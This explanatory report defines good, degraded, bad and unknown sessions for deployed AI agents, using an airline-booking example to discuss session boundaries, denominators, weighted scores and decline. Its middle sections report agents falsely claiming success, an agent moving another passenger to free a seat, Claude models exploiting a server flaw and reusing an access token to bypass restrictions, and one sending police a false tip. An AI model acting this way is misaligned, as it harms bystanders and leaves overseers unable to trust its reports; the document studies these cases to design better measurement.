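# Session-level quality metrics for deployed AI agents: defining good, bad and degraded sessions

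## What is an agent session, and what does a session metric measure?

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop, which lets it use tools and take several steps towards a goal. At each step the model writes text that usually triggers a tool call, such as a database query, a web search or a command. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until it meets a stop condition. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of such runs at anything from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

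Organisations that run agents commonly count sessions to measure how often the work goes well. A session is a stretch of agent activity, with a stated start and end, that someone judges as one unit. Each session gets a label, and a workable set is good, degraded, bad and unknown. A session is good if the agent met the goal, broke no hard constraint and kept effort and quality within stated limits. It is degraded if the agent met the goal and broke no hard constraint but missed one of those limits. It is bad if the agent missed the goal or broke a hard constraint, and unknown if the evidence does not show which label applies. No standard defines these terms, so these definitions are a proposal, and each has awkward cases.

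For example, a customer with a seat on Tuesday's flight to Lisbon might ask an airline's customer-service agent to move the booking to Thursday the 12th. The agent asks for the booking reference, and the customer gives it. The agent then calls one tool to fetch the booking and another to list Thursday's flights. It quotes a fee of €40 and, once the customer agrees, calls a tool to change the booking and sends a confirmation. A turn is one message from the customer together with the agent's response. The trace is the record of the model calls, the tool calls and their results.

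### Steps, sessions and the whole service

An operator can measure this agent at three levels. For each step, the operator checks whether the tool call returned without an error and how long it took. For each session, the operator checks whether the customer now has a seat on the right flight at the right fee, and agreed to pay that fee. For the service as a whole, the operator checks what share of this week's sessions went well and whether that share has fallen.

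A session can fail even when every step succeeds. If the agent wrongly picks Thursday the 19th, the lookup and search still work, the change tool still receives a valid flight number and returns a success code, and the confirmation email still goes out. A dashboard of tool errors shows nothing. It also shows nothing if the agent writes that the change is done without having called the change tool, because no step failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, in which a flight-booking agent may announce a booking, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Engineers at Salesforce similarly advise checking for refunds in the billing system rather than in the chat.

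A session can also succeed when some of its steps fail. Suppose the flight search times out twice, but the agent tries again and the customer has the right seat two minutes later. The timeouts raise the step error rate, but the session is still good, or at worst degraded if the delay exceeded a stated limit.

An agent that performs well on individual steps can still have a mediocre session success rate. If a booking change takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right in about 82% of sessions. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are seldom independent and agents recover from some of them. The same multiplication applies to users who return. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

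Measuring quality across the whole service requires a baseline. A fall from 90% good sessions to 84% is measured over thousands of sessions, so nobody will find it by reading one trace.

### Where a session starts and ends

A session can end when someone closes it, when nothing has happened for a set time, or when the task is complete. An explicit close gives an exact end time, but many customers get what they came for and leave without closing the session. An idle timeout always fires, and any program can apply it the same way, but its length is arbitrary and it doesn't distinguish a satisfied customer from one who gave up. Task completion is closest to what the operator wants to judge, but someone has to decide when the task was complete, which is already much of the work of labelling the session.

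Most systems mix these rules. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains shared formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. For web and phone applications, its *Semantic conventions for session* defines a session as the period covering all activity by the application and its user. A session typically ends through inactivity or a timeout, and any later activity gets a new identifier.

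Microsoft has several rules for when a session or conversation ends in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. In Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session counts as abandoned if it times out after 30 minutes without a resolution or a hand-over. A hand-over to a human ends the session whether or not the customer reaches one. In Microsoft's *Key concepts*, a conversation times out after 36 minutes of inactivity and can contain several sessions. Another Microsoft page adds a 60-minute cap, after which the next message opens a new session. For billing, a session ends when the user closes it, after 60 minutes or after 100 turns. A Microsoft support article describes a customer who was confused by very different counts of billed sessions in two of the company's reports.

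All of these numbers are valid, but two programs will divide messages into the same sessions only if someone has written out the full rule. For the booking agent, a session might start with the first message that asks for something and end when the customer closes the chat, the agent hands over to a person, or 30 minutes pass without a message, whichever comes first. A separate request would start a new session. If the customer returned within 24 hours about the same request, the new messages would belong to the old session.

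### Hard cases for the boundary

The customer hears about the €40 fee, leaves to ask a travelling companion, and comes back an hour later to accept. A 30-minute timeout alone would count this as one abandoned session and one suspiciously quick success, while the rule above counts it as one good session. OpenTelemetry's `session.previous_id` field supports this by linking a continued session to the one before it. The two sessions must have different identifiers, so they are joined later, during analysis. The hour's wait should not count toward the agent's time limit, because it would turn a good session into a degraded one.

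**One conversation can contain several tasks.** If an agent changes a customer's flight but then botches a baggage fee refund, a single label can't describe both results. Microsoft divides sessions by topic, so one conversation can produce several. In Copilot Studio's older "classic" mode, it ties a session to the last custom topic the user triggered, so a session that began with a flight change and ended with baggage would be recorded under baggage. Splitting by request is cleaner but takes some judgement. Choosing a seat on the new flight is part of the flight change, but the baggage refund is a separate request because the customer might have written in about that alone. If an operator instead labels the whole conversation bad when any request fails, long conversations will probably look worse. Two independent requests that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time.

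**A task can span several sessions.** Suppose a partner airline has to approve the change and takes three days. The agent cannot move the customer during the first session, so it is fairer to judge that session by whether the agent sent the partner a correct request and clearly told the customer what happens next. The follow-up session has its own goal. Both sessions can be good and the customer can still miss Thursday's flight because the approval got lost between them. A task can therefore fail even when its sessions succeed, just as a session can fail even when its steps succeed. Sharing a task identifier across the sessions and measuring a separate success rate for tasks would reveal these failures.

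**Sub-agents.** The booking agent may pass the payment to a second agent with its own loop. The customer made one request, so there is one session, and the payment agent's run counts as a step inside it. Microsoft lists such child agents separately, with the number of calls and the share that completed successfully. Their runs should not be added to the session count, because with five sub-agent calls per customer, they would make up most of the denominator.

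**Scheduled runs with no user.** Suppose an agent rebooks passengers from cancelled flights every night. No user opens or closes a chat, so the session starts at the trigger and ends when the run exits or its deadline passes. Microsoft likewise starts the session when the agent receives the trigger's data. If the trigger fails, no session begins and the analytics omit the run, so a night when the scheduler breaks shows no bad sessions. Counting runs against the schedule catches this failure. If seven runs were due and only six happened, the missing run counts as bad.

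### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI. A working group started on them in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*. The basic unit in these conventions is the span, a record of one timed operation, and a trace is a tree of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical trace, with a span for the agent's run at the top and one beneath it for each model call and tool call. Five items matter for session metrics.

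| Item | What it records | In the booking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent` span | One invocation of an agent, with its name, model and token counts where available | The agent's run after the customer's message |
| `execute_tool` span | One tool call | The lookup, the flight search, the change |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | An identifier that ties a conversation's messages together | The same value on every turn |
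| `error.type` | The class of error, if the operation ended in one | "timeout" for a failed search; nothing for the wrong Thursday |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event | The name of a quality metric, with a score, label or explanation from an evaluator | "pass" or "fail", from whatever evaluator the airline runs |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the conversation identifier as "session, thread" but has no rule for when a conversation starts or ends, so the identifier doesn't solve the problem of where to draw session boundaries. Instrumentation fills in the field when the surrounding software has a value readily available.

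The evaluation event is the closest thing OpenTelemetry has to a session label. Under its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event attaches to a single operation or model response, and the possible labels depend on the metric and the evaluator. An airline could attach its verdict to the `invoke_agent` span, which works as long as a session consists of one invocation. In a chat where each turn starts a new invocation, there is no obvious place to record a verdict on the whole session, so the team needs its own convention. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, stresses that the event only carries an evaluator's result and that OpenTelemetry performs no evaluation.

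OpenTelemetry explains that message texts and tool arguments are also absent by default because they can contain sensitive data. A default trace of the booking session would show that the change tool ran and for how long, but not which Thursday the agent chose.

The conventions are still unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found them still marked "Development" there, with no official release, as of 21 August 2026. Greptime notes that version 1.41 changed how tool spans are named, so a team that builds session metrics on these fields should pin the version it uses. Even a complete trace in this format only identifies the session and lists its operations, so the operator must still decide whether the session went well.

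### The rate and its denominator

The basic session metric is a fraction:

**session success rate = good sessions ÷ eligible sessions**

A session is eligible if it contained a request the agent was meant to handle. Someone who opens the chat window and leaves has given the agent nothing to succeed or fail at. Microsoft's Copilot Studio labels every session "unengaged" at first, changes the label to "engaged" once the user triggers something substantive, and assigns outcomes only to engaged sessions. Its analytics page also excludes activity in the test panel, which is sensible for the same reason.

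A session's eligibility should depend only on what the customer did. If the agent crashes on the first message, a test that requires signs of agent activity may exclude the session, which removes the worst failures from the denominator. Evaluators should also decide in advance how to treat requests outside the agent's job, such as visa questions. One reasonable choice is to keep these sessions eligible and make a proper hand-over the goal.

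Unknown sessions belong in the denominator too. Suppose 100 of a week's 1,000 sessions contain no request. Of the 900 eligible sessions, 720 are good, 60 degraded, 70 bad and 50 unknown, so the rate of good sessions is 80%. If all 50 unknown sessions were in fact good, the rate would be nearly 86%, so the operator can claim that the true rate is between those two figures. Leaving out the unknown sessions raises the rate to about 85%, but only because the denominator is smaller.

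Users who stop responding may be satisfied or dissatisfied, but Copilot Studio can count both as resolved. In generative mode, it counts a session as "Resolved implied" when the session times out and no plan is still waiting for the user's input. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* likewise treats a session as resolved when the user leaves the closing survey unanswered. With the four labels, such sessions stay unknown until somebody checks the booking database.

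Labels can change after the fact. The customer with a seat on the 19th may notice the mistake only at the airport on the 12th, and a session that had been labeled good then becomes bad. Each label therefore needs a date and a note of the evidence, and the operator should keep the old label when a new one replaces it. A reported rate should also state how old the sessions were when it was calculated. Yesterday's sessions nearly always look better than last month's, if only because complaints about them have not arrived yet. Weeks are easier to compare if the operator fixes the official figure at, say, 14 days and reports later revisions separately.

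Any mistake in the stated goal also carries over into the metric. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, query and change a database and follow a policy document. They found errors in 25: nine tasks whose expected answers conflicted with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across the same 13 models. Specialists had written these goals in advance, and a live customer's request is usually vaguer. Anthropic suggests that a task is well stated if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on it.

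A service level objective sets a target for the rate, for example that 95% of eligible booking sessions over four weeks should be good. The remaining 5% is the error budget, the share of sessions that the operator will allow to fall short. Operators can set alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast failures use up this budget.

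## What makes a session good or bad?

What the session success rate measures depends on how a good session is defined. Four standards are plausible: the agent achieved the goal, the user was satisfied, the process was sound, or the agent broke no constraint. An ordinary flight change gets the same rating under all four, and the choice between them matters only when something unusual happens.

### Four standards

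Achieving the goal is the standard closest to what the customer came for. It also has the best evidence, because a program can often check the booking database without reading the chat. But it doesn't account for how the agent achieved the goal. Suppose Thursday's flight is full, and the agent frees a seat by moving another passenger to Friday. The session passes because the customer has the right seat at the right fee, regardless of the effect on the other passenger.

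User satisfaction reflects wishes that nobody wrote down. It can also be measured for requests with no database entry to check, such as advice on which fare to buy, and an unhappy customer may leave the airline whatever the database contains. But customers can only judge what they see, and *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often see an agent's final report and not the steps behind it. A customer who has a pleasant chat and gets a cheerful confirmation leaves happy, even if the agent booked the wrong Thursday. Satisfaction also misjudges correct refusals. If a customer demands that the agent waive a €40 fee and the airline's policy forbids it, a polite refusal annoys the customer even though the agent has done its job.

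A sound process matters because an agent can get the right result by luck. An agent that guesses a €40 fee without looking up the fare rules is right only when the fee happens to be €40. Reading the steps catches this before it costs anyone money. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites an evaluation of τ-bench in which 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks or fabricated communications. However, a process standard can also penalize a good session or pass a bad one. If a checklist requires a fare-rules lookup but the booking record already shows the fee, an agent that skips the lookup is penalized unnecessarily. An agent can also follow every step on the checklist using an out-of-date timetable and book the customer on a flight that no longer exists.

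Constraints prohibit actions that an operator will not accept whatever the result, such as charging a card without consent or showing one passenger another's details. Programs can check many of them on every session. However, an agent that refuses every request never breaks a constraint, so all of its sessions would be good if judged by constraints alone.

The working definition therefore requires that the agent met the goal and broke no hard constraint. Satisfaction and process matter less. A complaint is a reason to check the booking, and a process fault is a reason to look more closely at the session. The operator can also limit how much effort a customer should have to spend. But if the operator requires a step for its own sake, such as an identity check, that step is a hard constraint.

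The agent's goal should be to do what the customer asked as far as policy allows, and otherwise to refuse, give the reason and offer any alternative. If the goal were only to do what the customer asked, every correct refusal would count as a failure. Whoever labels the session has to know the policy, because an agent that refuses a permitted change has failed, even if it was polite.

### The same words in different products

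Vendors already use "good" and "bad" for different standards. Galileo, which makes software for evaluating AI applications, has a metric called Conversation Quality that labels a whole session GOOD or BAD based on tone, engagement and whether the user seems satisfied or frustrated with the bot. According to Galileo's documentation, the metric measures conversational flow rather than task success and leaves out actions without text, such as button clicks. Splunk, which makes monitoring software, defines its own Conversation Quality in almost the same words.

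Galileo compared the metric with human experts' labels on an internal dataset. Using GPT-4.1, the metric correctly labelled about 93% of the conversations the experts considered good and 83% of those they considered bad, so it measures what it is meant to measure fairly well. But a team that takes GOOD to mean "the booking is right" will misjudge sessions like the one that ended with a seat on the 19th, which had a friendly tone and a grateful customer.

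Oracle's *Monitor and Evaluate AI Agents* defines the error rate as the percentage of user sessions that ended in an error. Like a dashboard of tool errors, this rate misses the session with the wrong Thursday, and it may count a session as an error when only the confirmation email failed. Oracle also has a correctness score, but offers it only for evaluation, not for monitoring. The score compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, which live sessions don't have.

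An airline could therefore have 92% good sessions on one dashboard, a 1% error rate on another and the right booking in only 80% of sessions, and all three figures could be correct. "Satisfaction" would be a clearer name for what Galileo and Splunk measure.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and about 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

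### False success

In a false success, the agent reports completing the task although the goal was not met. Advani's study measures how often this happens and tests whether a detector can find it from the session record alone.

The main data are 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents from eight model families dealt with simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. At the end of each run, the benchmark compares the state of the environment with the state the task called for. What the agent wrote doesn't affect this comparison. The two states differed in 1,730 runs, which are the failures.

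Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" suggested a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human suggested an honest failure. A message that matched both sets, or neither, was ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. In a manual check of 200 runs, human labels agreed with the search for 91.5%, but the check left out the ambiguous runs, where disagreement is most likely.

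| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The percentage of failures that are false successes is easy to confuse with the percentage of all sessions that are. False successes made up nearly half of the airline agents' failures, but a customer would have encountered one in only about one in ten sessions.

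Results may have been so much better in telecoms because the simulated customer could independently check the system's state. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecoms was the only domain that allowed this and had just 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

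A second benchmark, AppWorld, does not rely on phrases. Its agents do tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps, and write "success" or "fail" to a database field when they finish. Separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as required. Agents declared success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a declaration. The rate fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. These figures cover only the two agent designs that ever reported failure. Advani excluded two others because they wrote "success" every time they finished.

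None of these rates will carry over directly to a live service. The AppWorld agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced those used in the τ²-bench runs. Benchmarks can also specify the wrong goal, as Kirgis and colleagues found in half of the τ-Bench Airline tasks they checked. If similar errors survive in τ²-bench, some of its "false successes" are sessions in which the agent did the right thing and reported it truthfully. But silent failures also occur outside benchmarks, and *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied them in a personal-assistant agent in continuous production.

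Advani tested two kinds of detector, one of which was the model judge, a language model that reads a session and labels it against written criteria. Advani used five judge models, each with five different prompts, to tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Adding the full task specification to the prompt didn't help.

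The judges seem to have relied on tone. They rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, since the honest agents had apologised or handed over while the others sounded confident. On AppWorld, which has no closing message, the judges tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign of completion, and none scored above 0.54.

Much simpler classifiers did better. They used the frequency of words and word pairs in a run, with more weight on the rarer ones. On τ²-bench, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. On AppWorld, the classifiers had to separate false successes from honest failures using only the sequence of calls, and the best one reached 0.95. In a typical false success there, the agent repeatedly read data, changed nothing and declared success.

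If reviewers examine the 10% of τ²-bench runs that the classifier ranks most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flags are false alarms. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds, so an operator could run it on every session.

The classifiers depend heavily on the vocabulary of their training domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.70 or below, although 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) warn more generally, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, that much of the reported performance of failure monitors comes from patterns that can be detected without a model, such as failing runs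 being longer. Before an airline trusts a new detector, it should check that the detector beats a rule that flags the longest sessions.

Where the airline can query the booking database, it should check the outcome there instead of guessing. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs to review, and checking outcomes directly where the stakes are higher. The agent's own report should never count as evidence that it met the goal. The airline should still record that report, because a session where the agent falsely claims success and one where it admits failure are both bad but do different amounts of harm. A customer who is told that the change is impossible can phone the airline, while one who is wrongly told that it is done turns up at the airport on the wrong day.

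### Why a hard constraint should be a veto

Averaging a constraint score with scores for the goal and the customer's satisfaction works badly, because agents often meet the goal by breaking a constraint. The agent that moved another passenger to Friday did so to get its own customer a seat. That violation lowers the constraint score but raises the other two.

Anthropic described real cases of this in a 9 October 2026 report on actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic classed most of these actions as persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script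 on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and completed the calculations. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token that a state agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor and used it to query a database without paying the agency's fee.

Both sessions went well if judged only by the goal, since the first agent finished its calculations and the second got its data. They might even average higher than a session in which the agent met the same obstacle, stopped and reported it. With a veto, both sessions are bad, whatever else the agent achieved.

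Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so the cases show that such sessions happen, but not how often they do. Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Training on a session score that lets reaching the goal outweigh breaking a constraint would create the same incentive.

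A veto covers only the rules someone thought to include. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logins, purchases and entering personal data but, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, did not forbid submitting forms. The agent arguably did what it was asked and broke no listed rule, yet hardly anyone would call the session good. A broader constraint, such as a ban on sending false information to anyone outside the test, would have caught it. Reviewers who find a case like this should add the missing constraint, date it, and apply it to older sessions too.

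A mistaken veto labels a good session bad. Suppose an operator has 20 constraints, and the automatic check for each wrongly reports a violation in 1% of clean sessions. If the errors are independent, about 18% of clean sessions will be labeled bad. The list of hard constraints should therefore be short, and a person should confirm violations where the check is unreliable. A useful test for each constraint is whether the operator would ever accept a violation in return for a better result. An airline might accept a slightly curt message if it gets a stranded passenger home, so courtesy is a quality limit, but it would not accept a charge to a card without consent, so consent is a hard constraint.

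### A weighted score or an ordered rule

The veto fits naturally into an ordered rule, which checks one thing at a time:

1. If the agent broke a hard constraint, the session is bad.
2. If the agent missed the goal, the session is bad.
3. If the session missed a stated limit on quality, time, cost or user effort, it is degraded.
4. Otherwise the session is good.

A session can be unknown at any step. However, one proven failure at step 1 or 2 makes it bad, even if evidence on the other step is missing. Step 3 needs separate discussion because what it includes determines what "degraded" means.

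The alternative is a weighted score. Suppose the airline gives the goal a weight of 0.4, constraints 0.3, customer satisfaction 0.2 and low effort 0.1, and marks each as 1 or 0. Here are four sessions under both methods:

| Session | Goal | Constraints | Satisfaction | Low effort | Weighted score | Ordered rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right seat, but the agent moved another passenger to free it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Bad |
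| Pleasant chat, seat on the wrong Thursday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Bad |
| Correct refusal to waive the fee, angry customer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Good |
| Right seat after 25 minutes and three requests for the same booking reference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Degraded |

The first and last sessions both score 0.7, but in one a customer had a tedious half-hour and in the other a stranger lost a seat. With any threshold, the airline must accept both or reject both, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

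Different weights can fix this. If the weight on constraints is larger than all the others combined, a session that breaks one always scores below a session that doesn't. If the weight on the goal is also larger than satisfaction and effort combined, the score separates bad sessions from the rest just as the ordered rule does. For example, the weights could be 0.55 for constraints, 0.3 for the goal, 0.1 for satisfaction and 0.05 for effort. With marks of 1 or 0, bad sessions would then score at most 0.70 and all others at least 0.85. But these weights only restate the ordered rule as arithmetic, and the rule is easier to explain.

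There is still a good case for a single score. It can detect a decline too small to change any labels, and it can give an agent that completes nine of ten parts of a long task more credit than one that completes none. It also makes comparison easy. Lu and colleagues used one score to rank 14 combinations of model and agent software on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, a difference that is useful to anyone choosing between the two coding products and would be hard to see from many separate metrics.

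In the same study, performance ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a company that wants an agent for human resources would learn little from the average. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single aggregate score captures whether an agent is ready for production.

Averaging over sessions also undoes the veto, even with the corrected weights. Suppose one version of the booking agent breaks a hard constraint in 1% of sessions and is otherwise perfect, for an average score of 0.9945. A second version never breaks a constraint but requires too much effort from the customer in 20% of sessions, for an average of 0.99. The first version scores higher, although it harms a customer or bystander in 1% of sessions and the second only wastes some people's time. An airline that wants a score can avoid this by counting constraint violations and missed goals separately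 and averaging only the remaining sessions.

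## What does "degraded" mean?

People who run agents use the word "degraded" for three different findings. A degraded session, as defined earlier, is one that would have been good if it had not missed a stated limit. A decline within a session is a fall in the quality of the agent's work from an earlier part of the session to a later one. A degraded service is one whose sessions, taken together, have become worse than a stated baseline. Each finding needs its own comparison:

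| Finding | What the operator compares | Airline example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded session | One session with limits written beforehand | The customer gets the right seat, but only after 25 minutes |
| Decline within a session | Later steps with earlier steps of similar difficulty in the same session | While moving a group of 40 passengers, the agent gets 19 of the first 20 right but only 12 of the last 20 |
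| Degraded service | Many recent sessions with many from a baseline period, for the same kinds of request | The share of good sessions falls from 90% to 84% |

An airline can have one of these problems without the others. If 7% of its sessions are degraded every week, the service is stable. If bad sessions rise from 5% to 10%, the service has degraded, even if no session is labeled "degraded". A session that goes badly from the first message to the last doesn't decline along the way.

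The baseline for a service has to have the same mix of requests as the sessions compared with it. Suppose the booking agent handles 95% of simple changes well and 70% of changes that involve a second airline. If a storm raises the share of two-airline requests from 10% to 40%, the overall rate falls from 92.5% to 85%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. The difference from the baseline also has to be larger than chance would produce from one week to the next.

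### Where the word comes from

The term "degraded" is older than AI agents. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues described a degraded mode, in which some of a system's functions have failed but users can still get some of the services they need. They called this a partial failure and suggested that a specification might name several such modes in advance, such as slow, limited or emergency service.

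Session limits likewise require someone to write down beforehand what counts as full service. But a degraded mode is a state of the system, whereas a session label applies to one finished piece of work. If a booking system can look up flights but not change them, it is in a degraded mode, and every customer who asks for a change has a bad session.

Some faults are visible only to users. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defined a grey failure as one where a system appears unhealthy to at least one user (which can be another program) while its own monitor reports it as healthy. For example, the part of a server that answers requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending the regular signal that monitoring software checks for. Such faults often start small, grow until users notice, and are detected by the monitor only when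 the system goes down. Similarly, an agent can book the wrong Thursday even though every tool returns a success code.

Most people know "degraded" from public status pages. Atlassian's *What is a component?*, a guide for companies that use its status-page software, uses "degraded performance" for a component that works but is slow or has some other minor problem, and "partial outage" for one that is completely broken for some customers. GitHub added a "Degraded Performance" state to its own status page in 2026. GitHub counts a major outage fully as downtime, a partial outage at 30% and degraded performance at zero, so a service could be degraded for a whole 90-day period and still show 100% uptime.

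Status pages mostly report slow or failed requests, so "degraded" doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an incident notice from 27 November, reported a rise in errors. But the company has also used its status page to report worse answers, as Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted of a notice headed "Model output quality". The difference matters to an airline that depends on the model, because it can retry a failed request automatically, but a worse answer looks like any other.

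### Limits for a degraded session

The following table applies the session label to a simple flight change. The numbers are illustrative. An airline would set its own based on what its customers tolerate and what it can afford.

| What to check | Good | Degraded | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time the customer spends waiting for the agent | Up to 10 minutes | More than 10 minutes | The delay cost the customer the seat |
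| Model and tool costs | Up to €0.50 | More than €0.50 | The agent broke a hard spending cap |
| Retries of a tool call | Up to 5 | More than 5 | A retry charged the card twice |
| User corrections | None or one | Two or more | The mistake was still there at the end |
| Partial completion | The agent did everything | An optional part is missing | A required part is missing |

Under the ordered rule, the worst entry in any row determines the label. If the cost record is missing and everything else is good, the label is unknown.

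A user correction is a message in which the customer repeats information or points out a mistake. Changes of mind and answers that only the customer could give don't count. The limit on retries partly duplicates the limits on time and cost, so it is useful mainly when repeated calls burden someone else, such as a partner airline. A session gets the same label whether it exceeds one limit or four, so the operator should also record which ones it exceeded.

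A session can take a long time simply because the task is hard. Suppose a family of six with tickets from two airlines wants to fly two days later. The agent checks both sets of fare rules, finds six seats and finishes in 22 minutes, about as long as an experienced human would need. Under the ten-minute limit, this session counts as degraded although nothing went wrong. A fairer limit would be, say, 30 minutes for requests that involve more than four passengers or a second airline.

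This longer limit should depend only on facts about the request. If it depended on the number of steps, an agent that ran forty needless searches on an easy task would get the longer limit. Limits based on the agent's own recent sessions have a similar flaw. A rule that flags the slowest 5% of each month's sessions will flag 5% every month, however slow the agent becomes.

A session can be degraded even when the agent does everything right. If a slow booking database makes the customer wait 15 minutes, the session is still degraded, because the label describes what happened, not who caused it. The cause belongs in a separate field, so that nobody tries to fix the agent when the problem is in the database.

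A customer asks for a seat on the 12th, and the agent offers one on Thursday the 19th. If the customer corrects the agent once and it then books the 12th, the session is good. If the agent offers the 19th again and the customer has to repeat the correction, the session is degraded.

A session with partly finished work can be bad or degraded, depending on what the agent left undone. If the agent moves three members of a family of four and leaves the fourth on Tuesday's flight, it has done 75% of the work, but the session is bad because the family wanted to travel together. If it moves all four but can't keep their window seats, the session is degraded, as long as the airline lists seat preferences as optional. The airline could reasonably make it a hard constraint that the agent never makes false statements about a booking, such as saying it kept the window seats when it didn't.

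Batches need their own rule. Suppose the nightly agent rebooks 197 of 200 unrelated passengers and gives staff a list of the other three. No passenger's journey depends on another's, so the airline might call the run degraded if at least 95% of passengers have new flights and staff know about the rest. It should still count passengers separately, since the run's overall result makes no difference to the three without a flight.

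### Decline within a session

A session label doesn't show when the trouble began. To measure a decline, the operator compares an early stretch of the session with a later one, using a metric such as the share of correct steps. The steps in both stretches must be similarly difficult, because people often leave the harder parts of a job until last.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured this over 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported some changes and asked a question with one exact answer. One message might report that a warehouse had received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now held. Other conversations tracked budgets, laboratory containers and project milestones. A program computed the correct answers.

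Şenol first tested three models on single questions to classify the questions as easy, medium or hard for each model. Each model then went through 30 conversations under two conditions. In one, the model received the full conversation, including its own earlier replies, whether right or wrong. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state.

With the full history, all three models fell from about 60% correct in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop. In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, the models answered 10% to 14% of questions correctly over turns 21 to 100 with the full history, and 82% to 86% with the summary.

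The summary shortens the input, removes earlier mistakes and supplies the correct state, so this comparison can't show which of the three helps. In a smaller experiment, Şenol isolated the effect of the model's own replies by either keeping them in the conversation or leaving them out. The experiment used 48 maths problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. When the replies were kept, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that difference could be chance.

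Şenol also checked whether an operator without the right answers could have noticed the decline. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all these measures, accuracy in the long conversations fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same turns:

- Stability, which measures how similar the model's reasoning is when it gets the same question several times, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.
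- Logical coherence, which measures how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, slipped from 0.54 to 0.47.
- Consistency, the rate at which repeated answers agree, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after the accuracy had already gone.

These measures test how consistent the answers are with each other, and wrong answers can be very consistent. A model that starts from 40 crates when the warehouse holds 25 can add and subtract correctly and still get every total wrong. An operator who watched only stability would have concluded that the agent was improving.

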